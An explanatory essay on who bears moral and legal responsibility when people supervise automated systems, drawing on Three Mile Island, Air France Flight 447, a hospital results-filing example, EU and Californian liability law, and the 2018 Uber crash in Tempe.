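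Those who believe there is a responsibility gap can reply that these critics are answering a different question. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four gaps in 2021, including one in culpability and another in public accountability. An inquiry might fully explain a death without finding anyone who deserves blame for it. John Danaher warned in 2016 that people who want someone to punish in such cases may pick a person who does not deserve it.

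Intermittent supervision usually leaves a smaller responsibility gap than the machines Matthias described. Although nobody at the hospital could have predicted that the program would misfile this patient's potassium result, anyone there could have seen that the sample the nurse checked would miss most errors. Whoever chose that sample can therefore be held accountable for the choice.

### The organisation that designed the role

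By that reasoning, accountability belongs mainly with the deployer. Ben Green argued in 2022 that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms rely on oversight that people mostly cannot provide, and so make flawed systems look acceptable. He wrote that before adopting an algorithm, agencies should justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

The deployer also controls most of what makes supervision possible. According to Chiodo and colleagues, Sterz and colleagues require four things of an effective overseer: an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of the oversight. The deployer provides the training and the stop button, and the workload and incentives it sets affect the overseer's self-control and intentions.

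But holding the organisation accountable can mean that no person ever explains anything. Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands in 1996. A purchasing team, a clinical lead and a software supplier may each have contributed a little to the fault, and each can blame the others. Supervisors might also take less care if they know they won't be blamed. An organisation can largely avoid both problems by naming the person who approved the supervisor's role and by keeping the supervisor answerable for their own conduct within it. Chiodo and colleagues would still hold a supervisor liable for proven malice or serious negligence, though they add that designers should build in safeguards against both.

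### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven asked what gives people meaningful control over a system, whether or not anyone is watching it, and proposed two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that the system's conduct can be traced to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Both conditions adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, in which people are responsible for actions that come from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons.

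The hospital's program fails the tracking condition for high potassium because it files those results away even though clinicians have an overwhelming reason to see them. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on the managers. If the person who approved the program understood its error rate and what a 5 per cent sample would miss, the outcome can be traced to that person. If nobody understood these things, adding a nurse who doesn't understand them either does not satisfy the condition.

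The test requires a system to follow somebody's reasons, but people's reasons conflict. The finance director wants fewer doctors reading normal results, while the patient wants a doctor to read his. In 2020, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio responded to this problem by ranking reasons, using partly automated cars as their example. Their ranking runs from a driver's immediate intentions to longer-term plans and the norms of society, and designers can then state which reasons should prevail in which circumstances. The ranking does not settle whose reasons are right when they conflict, so the test works better as a standard for designing a system than for dividing blame after an accident.

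### Moral crumple zones

In practice, the person nearest to a failure often gets the blame. Elish calls the human operator in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She developed the idea from two well-known accidents.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. A relief valve then opened to release pressure and jammed open, letting cooling water drain away. Backup pipes could not supply water because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed it. The operators had no direct reading of the water level, so they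 inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that the system had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and part of the reactor core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission criticised the plant's management and control room design, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish notes that managers had known about the clogging for weeks and kept the reactor running. The operators did make the accident worse, but in her account, the attention to their mistakes obscured the role of the people who had built the control room and decided how to maintain the plant.

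Thirty years later, on 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its Pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without reliable readings, the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly the Airbus A330 themselves with less protection than usual against a stall. One of them pulled the nose up. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings met the air too steeply to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down.

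The stall warning made things worse. When the angle became extreme, the computer rejected the reading as invalid and the warning stopped. If a pilot then lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

American news reports focused on the pilots. Elish attributes this partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so when a handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. She accepts that the crew had enough information to recover, but argues that the focus on them was disproportionate because the airline and the manufacturer had helped put them in a situation they were poorly prepared for.

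Operators do not become crumple zones in every accident. In the 1980s, a software error caused a radiation machine called the Therac-25 to give patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the malfunction unless a patient reported pain. Elish also points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiry, when the manufacturer had already been blamed. She expects crumple zones mainly right after a well-publicised accident.

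A few famous accidents and their headlines cannot establish how common the pattern is. Avery (2022), in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, drew on Elish's account of Flight 447 but wrote that nobody had tested how potential jurors assign fault after a machine hands control to a person. In Avery's experiments, participants put most of the fault on the human. Elish limits her claim to cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside.

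### How the Flight 447 case ended on appeal

The French courts took 17 years to decide whether responsibility for Flight 447 went beyond its crew, and they changed their minds more than once. Investigating judges dismissed the case against Air France and Airbus in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial. In 2023, the trial court acquitted both companies. It found them imprudent but saw "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports.

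On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined them €225,000 each, the maximum, according to its summary (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible".

In the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the judges list four faults by Airbus:

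- The cockpit display did not tell the crew in the first seconds what had caused the failure.
- Airbus had not introduced a stall recovery procedure before the accident. The court cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
- Airbus rated the sensor failure "major" when it should have been "dangerous", a rating that would have allowed the grounding of the aircraft.
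- Airbus was slow to tell airlines about the icing problem.

The judges found Air France at fault for not training its crews properly for this failure and for making too little use of reports from crews who had encountered the same icing in 2008 and 2009. They held that each fault contributed indirectly but certainly to the deaths, and rejected the defence that the pilots' mistakes alone had caused the crash.

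This strongly supports holding the organisation accountable, because most of the faults concern the crew's knowledge and training. The president of the victims' association, whose son died in the crash, said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots, according to Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026). But the ruling did not find that they had flown well, and accident investigators had concluded that the crew mishandled the sensor failure and pushed the aircraft into a stall. The pilots were dead and not on trial, so the judges never had to weigh a living supervisor's guilt against a company's.

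The convictions may be overturned. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court, which rules on points of law and could order another trial. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) objects that the ruling contradicts both the 2019 dismissal and the 2023 acquittal. Insurance Journal puts the fines at a few minutes of either company's revenue, so the convictions have mainly hurt their reputations so far.

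### Clinicians as liability sinks

Lawton and colleagues expect something similar to happen to doctors. They fear that clinicians will become "liability sinks". Like a heat sink drawing heat away from a machine, clinicians would absorb legal liability for recommendations they could neither shape nor fully understand. Usually, a program recommends a treatment and the clinician accepts it or substitutes their own decision. Under guidance from the National Health Service in England, a healthcare professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it.

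An injured patient has practical reasons to blame the clinician. Proving negligence usually takes less evidence and money than proving a defect in opaque software, and the hospital, as the employer, can pay the damages. But the patient must first prove that the clinician was at fault, and that finding stays with the clinician even when the hospital pays. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians involved in serious errors can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and that they will find it harder to learn from a mistake when nobody can explain how the program made it.

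The article makes a prediction based on how English law works, and does not count cases in which that prediction has come true. It also describes clinicians who decide every case themselves. Someone who samples a program's decisions afterwards has even less control, but may be a less obvious person to sue.

Lawton and colleagues suggest redesigning the task so that the diabetes program predicts how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, instead of recommending insulin. The doctor and patient would then discuss the options and choose. The doctor would still be liable for the decision, but would have actually made it. Fotheringham and Smith (2024) argue in *Accidental injustice* that legal responsibility for healthcare AI needs planning before the technology is adopted.

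### Attributing a decision and explaining it

More human involvement does not necessarily make accountability clearer. Chiodo and colleagues sort human involvement by how the person affects the computation. With "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the machine continue or stop it. With an "endpoint action", the machine leaves the last step to the person. With "involved interaction", the two pass the task back and forth. For example, a route planner could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several to choose from, or ask a series of questions about departure times, stops and types of road.

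Asking the driver a series of questions makes the result easier to explain, because each question reveals something about what the machine is doing. It also makes responsibility harder to assign, because a dangerous route could result from the driver's third answer, the machine's response to it, or the combination. When the driver only accepts or rejects one route, their contribution is clear but the machine's reasoning stays hidden. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

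They reach that conclusion by reasoning about types of computation and do not measure it in working systems. Good records might make the trade-off less severe, although Chiodo and colleagues warn that the effect of each human answer may remain unknown even with a full record. Their argument also helps explain why moral crumple zones form. A single click on "approve" is the easiest human contribution to identify after an accident, but the person who clicked may have understood little about what they were approving. An organisation can name a person for every decision without giving that person any real control.

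For cases where nobody can separate the contributions, Chiodo and colleagues draw on British asbestos claims. Workers had developed mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, after exposure at several employers, and could not prove which exposure had caused it. In 2006, the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Parliament reversed that rule for mesothelioma within months, allowing victims to recover the full amount from any one responsible employer. The law can therefore compensate people without full proof of causation, but lawmakers may not accept dividing liability by percentage.

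### What the arrangement has to specify

To hold a supervisor fairly accountable, the deployer has to define the supervisor's task, authority and protections before anything goes wrong. The hospital should state which results the nurse checks, what kinds of error to look for, and that the nurse is not responsible for catching errors in the other 3,800. It must also give the nurse the authority to correct a result and suspend the program without asking permission, and protect the nurse from punishment if a reasonable suspension turns out to have been unnecessary.

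The time needed for checks is easy to calculate but can be overlooked. At two minutes each, 200 checks take six hours and 40 minutes. If the hospital allows only two hours, the nurse has 36 seconds per result, and the hospital has in effect decided what the nurse will miss by setting that limit.

The information should include the potassium reading as well as the program's label, the program's known weaknesses, and reports of similar errors elsewhere. Air France crews had reported the icing problem before Flight 447, but the airline did not turn those reports into useful warnings for other pilots.

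Records should show what the nurse saw, how long they had to review it, which version of the program was running and what they did, including any decision to leave a result alone. These records can expose carelessness, but a careful supervisor can also use them as a defence. A log showing that the nurse clicked through 200 results is weak evidence that they considered each one, so someone also needs to test whether the nurse's checks catch errors, perhaps by adding results with known mistakes.

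Finally, the nurse needs to answer to someone who understands the work and can act on the nurse's reports. That person has to answer to someone too, or accountability stops with the nurse. Suppose the nurse reports in March that the program keeps misfiling potassium, and the medical director leaves it running with the same 200 checks. If a patient's heart stops in April, the nurse can produce the report, and the medical director has to explain to the hospital's board and its regulator why nothing changed.

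## Who is liable for an error the supervisor missed?

An injured person has to prove a separate case against each defendant. The patient whose potassium result was filed as normal could sue the nurse, the hospital or the software company. English and American courts would consider much the same questions, though the details of the law vary between the two countries and among American states.

### The nurse and the employer

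Suppose the potassium result was among the nurse's 200 on Wednesday morning, and the nurse clicked past it. To win a negligence claim, the patient must show that the nurse owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable nurse, and so caused his injury. Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) lists factors that set the standard, including the size of the risk, the seriousness of the harm, the cost of precautions and the usefulness of what the defendant was doing. The less time the hospital allowed for each result, the harder it would be to show that the nurse was negligent.

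Supervisors cannot realistically check some of a system's results. Htin gives the example of a program that finds tumours from patterns in an image that no human eye can detect. A doctor cannot verify its findings with reasonable effort or expense, so failing to catch its mistakes may not be negligent.

The hospital would be vicariously liable for the nurse's negligence, which helps the patient because hospitals have money and insurance. But vicarious liability does not usually cover the negligence of independent contractors, so a hospital that paid an outside firm to do the morning check might escape it.

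Vicarious liability also requires the employee to have done something wrong. In the original example, the result was not among the 200, and the nurse did the job properly. The hospital is therefore not vicariously liable, and the patient needs a claim based on the hospital's own decisions or on the program.

### The hospital's own decisions

According to the Justice Speakers Institute, a training organisation for the justice system, a deployer can be negligent by choosing an unsuitable system, failing to train staff on its limitations or running it without adequate human oversight. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, reports that early complaints about AI take a broad view of such duties, but the courts must decide whether the duties exist. Htin would include a duty to train supervisors for failures. American railway regulations impose such a duty by requiring training on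 the limits of automated train control.

The patient might argue that the hospital should have checked more results. Checking all 4,000 results at two minutes each would take about 133 hours of nursing a day, which would cost about $6,700 a day at a hypothetical $50 an hour. A fixed rule that sent every high potassium level to a doctor might cost a one-time $5,000. If the hospital knew that the program mishandled potassium, a court could much more easily fault it for leaving out the rule than for not hiring enough nurses to check every result.

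The argument for more checks is also weak on causation. The patient must normally prove that he would probably have escaped injury if the hospital had taken proper care. Suppose a court decides that 400 random checks a day would have been reasonable. His result would have had a 10 per cent chance of reaching the nurse instead of 5 per cent, so she would probably still not have seen it, and he could not prove that the hospital's carelessness caused his injury. On these numbers, he could prove it only if reasonable care required more than 2,000 checks a day. The fixed rule avoids this difficulty because it would certainly have caught his result.

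Some courts compensate patients for a lost chance. The highest court in Massachusetts accepted such claims in medical negligence cases in 2008, but the House of Lords rejected one in England in 2005. Where courts allow these claims, a patient who lost a 5 per cent chance might recover only about 5 per cent of his damages. A hospital that checks results by random sampling can therefore face little liability to any one patient, even if it checks far too few results overall.

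### A defective program

*Humans Outside the Loop* (Tschider, 2024) applies American law's three kinds of product defect to AI. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the manufacturer is liable for it however careful it was. A design defect is a flaw in the intended design itself. Most states judge it by weighing the product's risks against the cost of reducing them, and the injured person often has to identify a reasonable alternative design. The third kind is a failure to warn of a risk.

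The misfiled potassium result would probably count as a design defect, and the fixed rule could be the alternative design. But the patient would need an expert to show that the rule was practical, and the software company holds most of the evidence. Tschider adds that developers design, train and test AI in repeated cycles, which makes design harder to distinguish from manufacture. So one court might hold the company strictly liable for a fault that another would judge under negligence standards.

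The patient may not be able to bring a product liability claim. American courts have often treated software as a service, although some recent decisions have treated it as a product. If the program is a service, he has to prove that the company was negligent, which includes showing that it could have foreseen the harm. Tschider warns that courts may dismiss a claim when an AI system behaves completely unexpectedly. She suggests that courts instead ask which party had the best information about what could go wrong, and she expects that this will usually be the developer.

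The company's warning could also be defective. If the company knew that the program was less reliable for potassium results and did not tell the hospital, the patient could argue that a proper warning would have led the hospital to add its own rule. A general notice that "all results require clinical review" would be much less useful than a specific warning, because it does not identify which results need closer review.

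Contracts can move the cost again. In one of Tschider's examples, a manufacturer using AI-controlled robots agrees to protect the robot company from claims if the manufacturer fails to follow the manual. If the manual requires active supervision, the manufacturer can end up paying for almost any accident. A contract between the hospital and the software company would not normally stop the patient from suing the software company, but it might require the hospital to reimburse the company.

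### When the supervisor's lapse comes last

If the nurse did click past the result, the software company can argue that the nurse caused the injury. In law, a superseding cause is a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. It usually has to be something the wrongdoer could not reasonably have expected.

A missed result does not easily meet that test. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, explains that a later act does not end a defendant's liability if the defendant was negligent partly because that act was likely. A company that relies on people to catch its program's errors should expect them to miss some. The company would have a stronger defence if the nurse had understood the danger and deliberately hidden the result.

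A foreseeable lapse does not excuse the nurse either. The nurse and the company can both be at fault, and a court may then divide the loss between the company and the hospital, which is liable for the nurse's negligence. Suppose the patient's loss is $1 million, the court assigns 60 per cent to the company and 40 per cent to the hospital, and the company is bankrupt. The patient can collect the full $1 million from the hospital under joint and several liability, but only $400,000 under several liability, which many American states use in at least some cases.

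### Relying on attention that people cannot sustain

Predictable lapses of attention can also be evidence that a product is defective. In an early American case, John Bexiga, an 18-year-old factory worker in New Jersey, was feeding metal discs into a power press by hand when the ram came down and crushed his fingers. The press had no guard. The manufacturer argued that its customers were expected to install one and that Bexiga had been careless. In 1972, the Supreme Court of New Jersey sent the case back for trial and refused to allow the carelessness defence. It reasoned that a worker's slip could not excuse leaving out a safety device meant to protect against that kind of slip.

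The same reasoning applies to a system that needs someone to watch it for hours while almost nothing happens. Vigilance fades, so a developer that relies on constant attention has included an unreliable part in its safety design. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) criticises lawmakers for similarly adding a person to fix an algorithm's flaws without considering how the two will work together.

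The injured person still has to show that a safer design was possible, such as a monitor that detects when a driver looks away, a system that works only on suitable roads, or a task that keeps the supervisor involved. If no practical alternative existed, a court that requires one may find no design defect, even if the supervisor's lapse was nearly inevitable.

### The case against the warned user

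There is a serious argument for leaving the loss with a supervisor who was warned. A driver who buys partial automation gets the convenience, is told to watch the road and can do so at any moment. If the manufacturer pays whenever that driver looks away, the driver has less reason to be careful, and careful owners help cover the cost through higher prices. A comment in the *Restatement (Second)* gives this view some support. Under that comment, a seller may assume that people will read and follow a warning, and a product that is safe when they do is not defective.

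Under the later *Restatement (Third)*, by contrast, a manufacturer that can reasonably remove a danger by changing the design should generally do that instead of issuing a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. This is the better rule for fading attention, because a driver can read the warning, agree with it and still be unable to keep following it for two hours.

A user can also lose some or all of a claim by assuming the risk. Tschider explains that the defendant must typically show that the user knew about the danger, understood how serious it was and chose to face it. She doubts that AI users meet this standard when even the developers may not understand how the AI fails. But she found that manuals and liability limits had helped Tesla defeat most lawsuits over its driver-assistance features, before a Florida jury found the company partly liable in *Benavides v. Tesla* in 2025.

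The argument about warned users is strongest when the user is also the person injured. It does not justify denying compensation to a pedestrian who never agreed to anything, and it is weak when applied to a nurse whose manager assigned the task. If a court reduces an injured driver's damages in proportion to their fault, the driver still has a reason to pay attention. Someone who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to fool the monitor should bear a larger share of the fault than someone whose mind wandered.

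### How much a precaution is worth

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a case about a missing supervisor. In January 1944, a barge broke loose in New York harbour and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand, deciding the case in 1947, concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if:

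B < P × L

Suppose a camera detects when a driver looks away and slows the car if the driver does not respond. It costs $150 per car and removes a 1-in-50,000 chance, over the car's lifetime, of a crash that would cause $10 million in harm.

P × L = $10,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = $200

The camera costs $150 per car and prevents $200 in expected harm, so reasonable care requires it. Across a million cars, the manufacturer would spend $150 million to prevent about 20 crashes that would together cause $200 million in harm.

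If the camera prevented only 70 per cent of those crashes, it would save $140 per car and the formula would no longer require it. The formula would also not require it if the original risk were 1 in 100,000. The true probability may be unknown when a system is new, so Htin proposes that deployers report serious failures and near misses to a central database, and points out that insurers also collect such information.

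Paying attention takes effort, so the manufacturer would be wrong to say that drivers could prevent the same crashes for free. If the owner uses the system for 2,000 hours over the car's life, the expected loss of $200 is 10 cents an hour. Even if unbroken concentration prevented every one of these crashes, it would pass the test only if the driver's effort were valued at less than 10 cents an hour. If telling drivers to concentrate prevented only a quarter of the crashes, the limit would be 2.5 cents.

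A court is likely to focus on the moment when the driver failed to look up, because looking up then would have taken almost no effort. In 1988, the legal scholar Mark Grady distinguished durable precautions, like a guard on a machine, from precautions that people must repeat, like a glance at the road. He argued that courts hold people negligent for missing one repetition, even though a perfect record would take more effort than it was worth. The driver can therefore be negligent for a lapse that nearly everyone would eventually make. A manufacturer selling a million cars can be practically certain that such lapses will occur, and it can install a durable precaution against them.

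The formula does not settle every case, because courts also consider custom, regulations and what people are entitled to expect. Some scholars also object to deciding what one person owes another by adding up costs. The formula is still useful for checking the claim that more human vigilance is the cheap option.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes several of these questions easier for an injured person. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. Member states must write the new rules into their national law.

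The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or is accessed over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. AI developers count as manufacturers, and a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defect without proof of negligence. It also stays liable for defects that come from software updates within its control.

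Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. According to the directive's recitals, which explain the reasons for its rules, this includes misuse caused by a machine operator's "lack of concentration". The recitals also state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A person injured through a foreseeable lapse therefore has a strong argument, although a court must still decide whether the product was less safe than the public could expect.

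The new rules also help with evidence. An injured person who makes a plausible claim can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The manufacturer can request evidence from the claimant too. Courts must presume that the product was defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the required evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include a rule under the EU's AI Act
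- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

A further presumption applies when the technology makes a defect, or its link to the injury, excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then has to show only that the defect or link is likely. According to the recitals, someone suing over an AI system should not have to explain how the system works to qualify for this presumption. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, unless national law has removed that defence.

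The directive treats the fault of a third party differently from the fault of the injured person. If the program was defective and the nurse also missed the error, the software company owes the patient the full amount, because the nurse is a third party. The company may then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. The same holds for a pedestrian hit by a defective car whose driver was looking at a phone. But if the driver is injured, a court may reduce or refuse the driver's compensation because of the driver's own negligence.

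These rules leave two large gaps. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss by themselves. A person wrongly refused a loan or a job by an automated system must claim under another law. The directive also does not generally make deployers liable. The hospital would count as a manufacturer if it built the program for its own use, or if it substantially modified the program without the developer's involvement and then put it into service. Otherwise, a patient who blames the hospital for its 200 checks must rely on national negligence law.

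The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people bring fault-based claims. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2024) explains that national fault-based rules suit AI poorly because victims must identify a wrongful act or omission within a complex and opaque system. The proposal would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume a link between a defendant's fault and the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. EU law now gives an injured person more help against the company that made a system than against the organisation that failed to supervise it.

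### California's limit on blaming the machine

California has taken a much narrower step. Since January 2026, under AB 316 (section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code), defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared before the final vote, found no case in which a defendant had won with the argument that the law now bars. It cites a Canadian dispute in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

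Business groups worried that courts would read the California bill as barring any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to make clear that defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

Those remaining defences matter a great deal to supervisors. The software company could not argue in a Californian court that its program had misfiled the potassium result on its own, but it could still argue that the nurse should have caught the error. Because the law stops defendants from blaming the machine, it may give them more reason to blame the person supervising it. The law also gives the patient no new claim, and he must still prove negligence or a defect.

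### Proposals for reform

Strict liability for developers would give the patient a better chance of payment, since he would no longer have to prove that anyone was careless. It would also give developers a reason to reduce risks that they can leave to victims under negligence law. Suppose a car with the $150 camera still has a 1-in-250,000 chance of a $10 million crash, and nothing more can be done at a reasonable price. The expected loss is $40 per car. Victims bear that loss under negligence law, but strict liability would shift it to the manufacturer, which would then have to include the $40 in its price and would have a reason to keep looking for a cheaper fix.

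Htin objects that strict liability would act as a tax on innovation and could punish open-source developers for what other people do with their work. Strict liability could also weaken the deployer's incentive to supervise. If the software company always paid for missed errors, the hospital would save money by cutting the nurse's checks from 200 to 50. Courts can reduce this problem by letting the company recover part of the cost from a careless hospital.

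Legal writers disagree about which kind of liability is best. An article in Lawfare argues that strict liability and product liability focus on the technology and spare the people who built it the scrutiny they would face under negligence law. A reviewer of Bryan Choi's *AI Malpractice* (2024) in the law journal Jotwell prefers strict liability in the near term. It is more favourable to victims while courts still know little about what careful AI development looks like. Examining the developer's conduct may teach the industry more, but the victim has to pay for the lawyers and experts who do it.

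Htin proposes a compromise in which a court would presume the developer negligent when an injury is unexplained, so the patient would not have to find the exact mistake. The developer could rebut this presumption by showing that it had followed a recognised standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. But a company can follow a risk-management process and still release a program that misfiles potassium, and the injured patient could then receive no compensation.

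A compensation fund would pay injured people without making them prove fault or a defect. In 2019, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a manufacturer-funded one for people injured by highly automated vehicles. The United States compensates some vaccine injuries through a fund financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents for each disease it prevents. The European Union's directive allows member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover compensation from anyone liable.

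A fund's effect on safety depends on how it charges manufacturers. Suppose one carmaker's vehicles cause two $10 million crashes per million cars, and another's cause six. The crashes cost $20 per car for the first and $60 for the second. If both sold the same number of cars, a flat levy of $40 per car would cover the total, but the safer company would be subsidising the more dangerous one. Charging each according to its record would restore the incentive to prevent crashes. Rates would be harder to set for small developers with few past claims, and a fund for car crashes would not compensate the hospital's patient.

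Tschider wants to shift liability from the human in the loop to the people outside it who design, train, test and sell the system. She uses "in the loop" broadly, to include people who only supervise. Under her proposal, developers would have to make AI safe enough to run without supervision. A developer could rely on a supervisor only by showing that the person was adequately prepared. Contracts that pushed liability onto individual users would be unenforceable. Injured people could more easily prove a design defect and could obtain the developer's internal risk assessments.

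This would change incentives more directly than the other proposals, because a developer could no longer make up for a weak design by adding a person to watch it. It might also keep some useful systems off the market. A program that is unsafe alone but works well with a skilled reviewer would need proof that reviewers can do their part, which could be expensive for a small company. Tschider reserves strict liability mainly for high-risk products and systems that keep learning in use, so many victims would still have to prove a defect in court. Her full plan also needs a new statute and a regulator, which she accepts may not be politically possible.

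Her test would change what the software company has to prove about the hospital's program. The company could not defend a design that misfiles dangerous potassium levels by pointing out that a nurse checks the results. It would have to show that the nurse had the training, time and information to catch such errors. If the nurse checked only a random 5 per cent of results, the company would have no such defence for the other 95 per cent.

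## How does the law treat drivers who supervise automated cars?

In most cars that can steer themselves, the law requires the driver to watch the road the whole time, but in a few, the driver may legally look away until the car signals them to take over.

Engineers describe the difference with a scale from SAE International, a standards organisation. Level 2 is partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, which the driver must monitor constantly. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in certain conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver must take over when the car signals.

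A Level 2 driver who reads a message for ten seconds has failed in their duty, even if the car drives safely during that time. Level 3 cars are designed to let the driver do this, so the driver is at fault only for missing a request to take over or ignoring something obviously wrong.

Test cars complicate this because their technology may be more advanced than the driver's role suggests. Uber designed the car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, to drive a whole route by itself, but the system was unfinished, so Uber paid someone to sit behind the wheel and watch the road.

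### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Uber's modified Volvo was on its second lap of a test route with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour and killed her.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

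| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Laser sensors class her alternately as a vehicle and an unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | System classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | System classes her as an unknown object partly in the lane and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
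| 1.2 | System places her fully in the car's path and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | System sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | System disengages | Turns the wheel |

The system detected Herzberg early but never identified her as crossing the road. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her movement. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

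When the system finally registered an emergency, it paused for one second. Uber had programmed the pause because it was worried about false alarms, and it intended the car to check the hazard or the driver to take over during that time. The car gave no alert when the pause began. By the time it ended, the system could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, and it did not brake hard because Uber had not designed it to do so just to soften an impact.

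Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

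While the car was moving, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. Records from a video service showed her account streaming a television show for the whole trip. Investigators found that she had a clear view of Herzberg and that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The car could have stopped in time if she had braked hard about two seconds before impact.

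The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing of the road and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. A camera filmed every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode without a reprimand and had received an award for her performance. On her first lap that night, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert the driver and a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. These cameras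 would probably have caught her looking down on that first lap, more than 23 minutes before Herzberg died.

### Why only the driver faced charges

The NTSB does not assign legal fault, so prosecutors had to decide whether anyone had committed a crime. The local Maricopa County prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before and passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Polk (2019) wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no further explanation.

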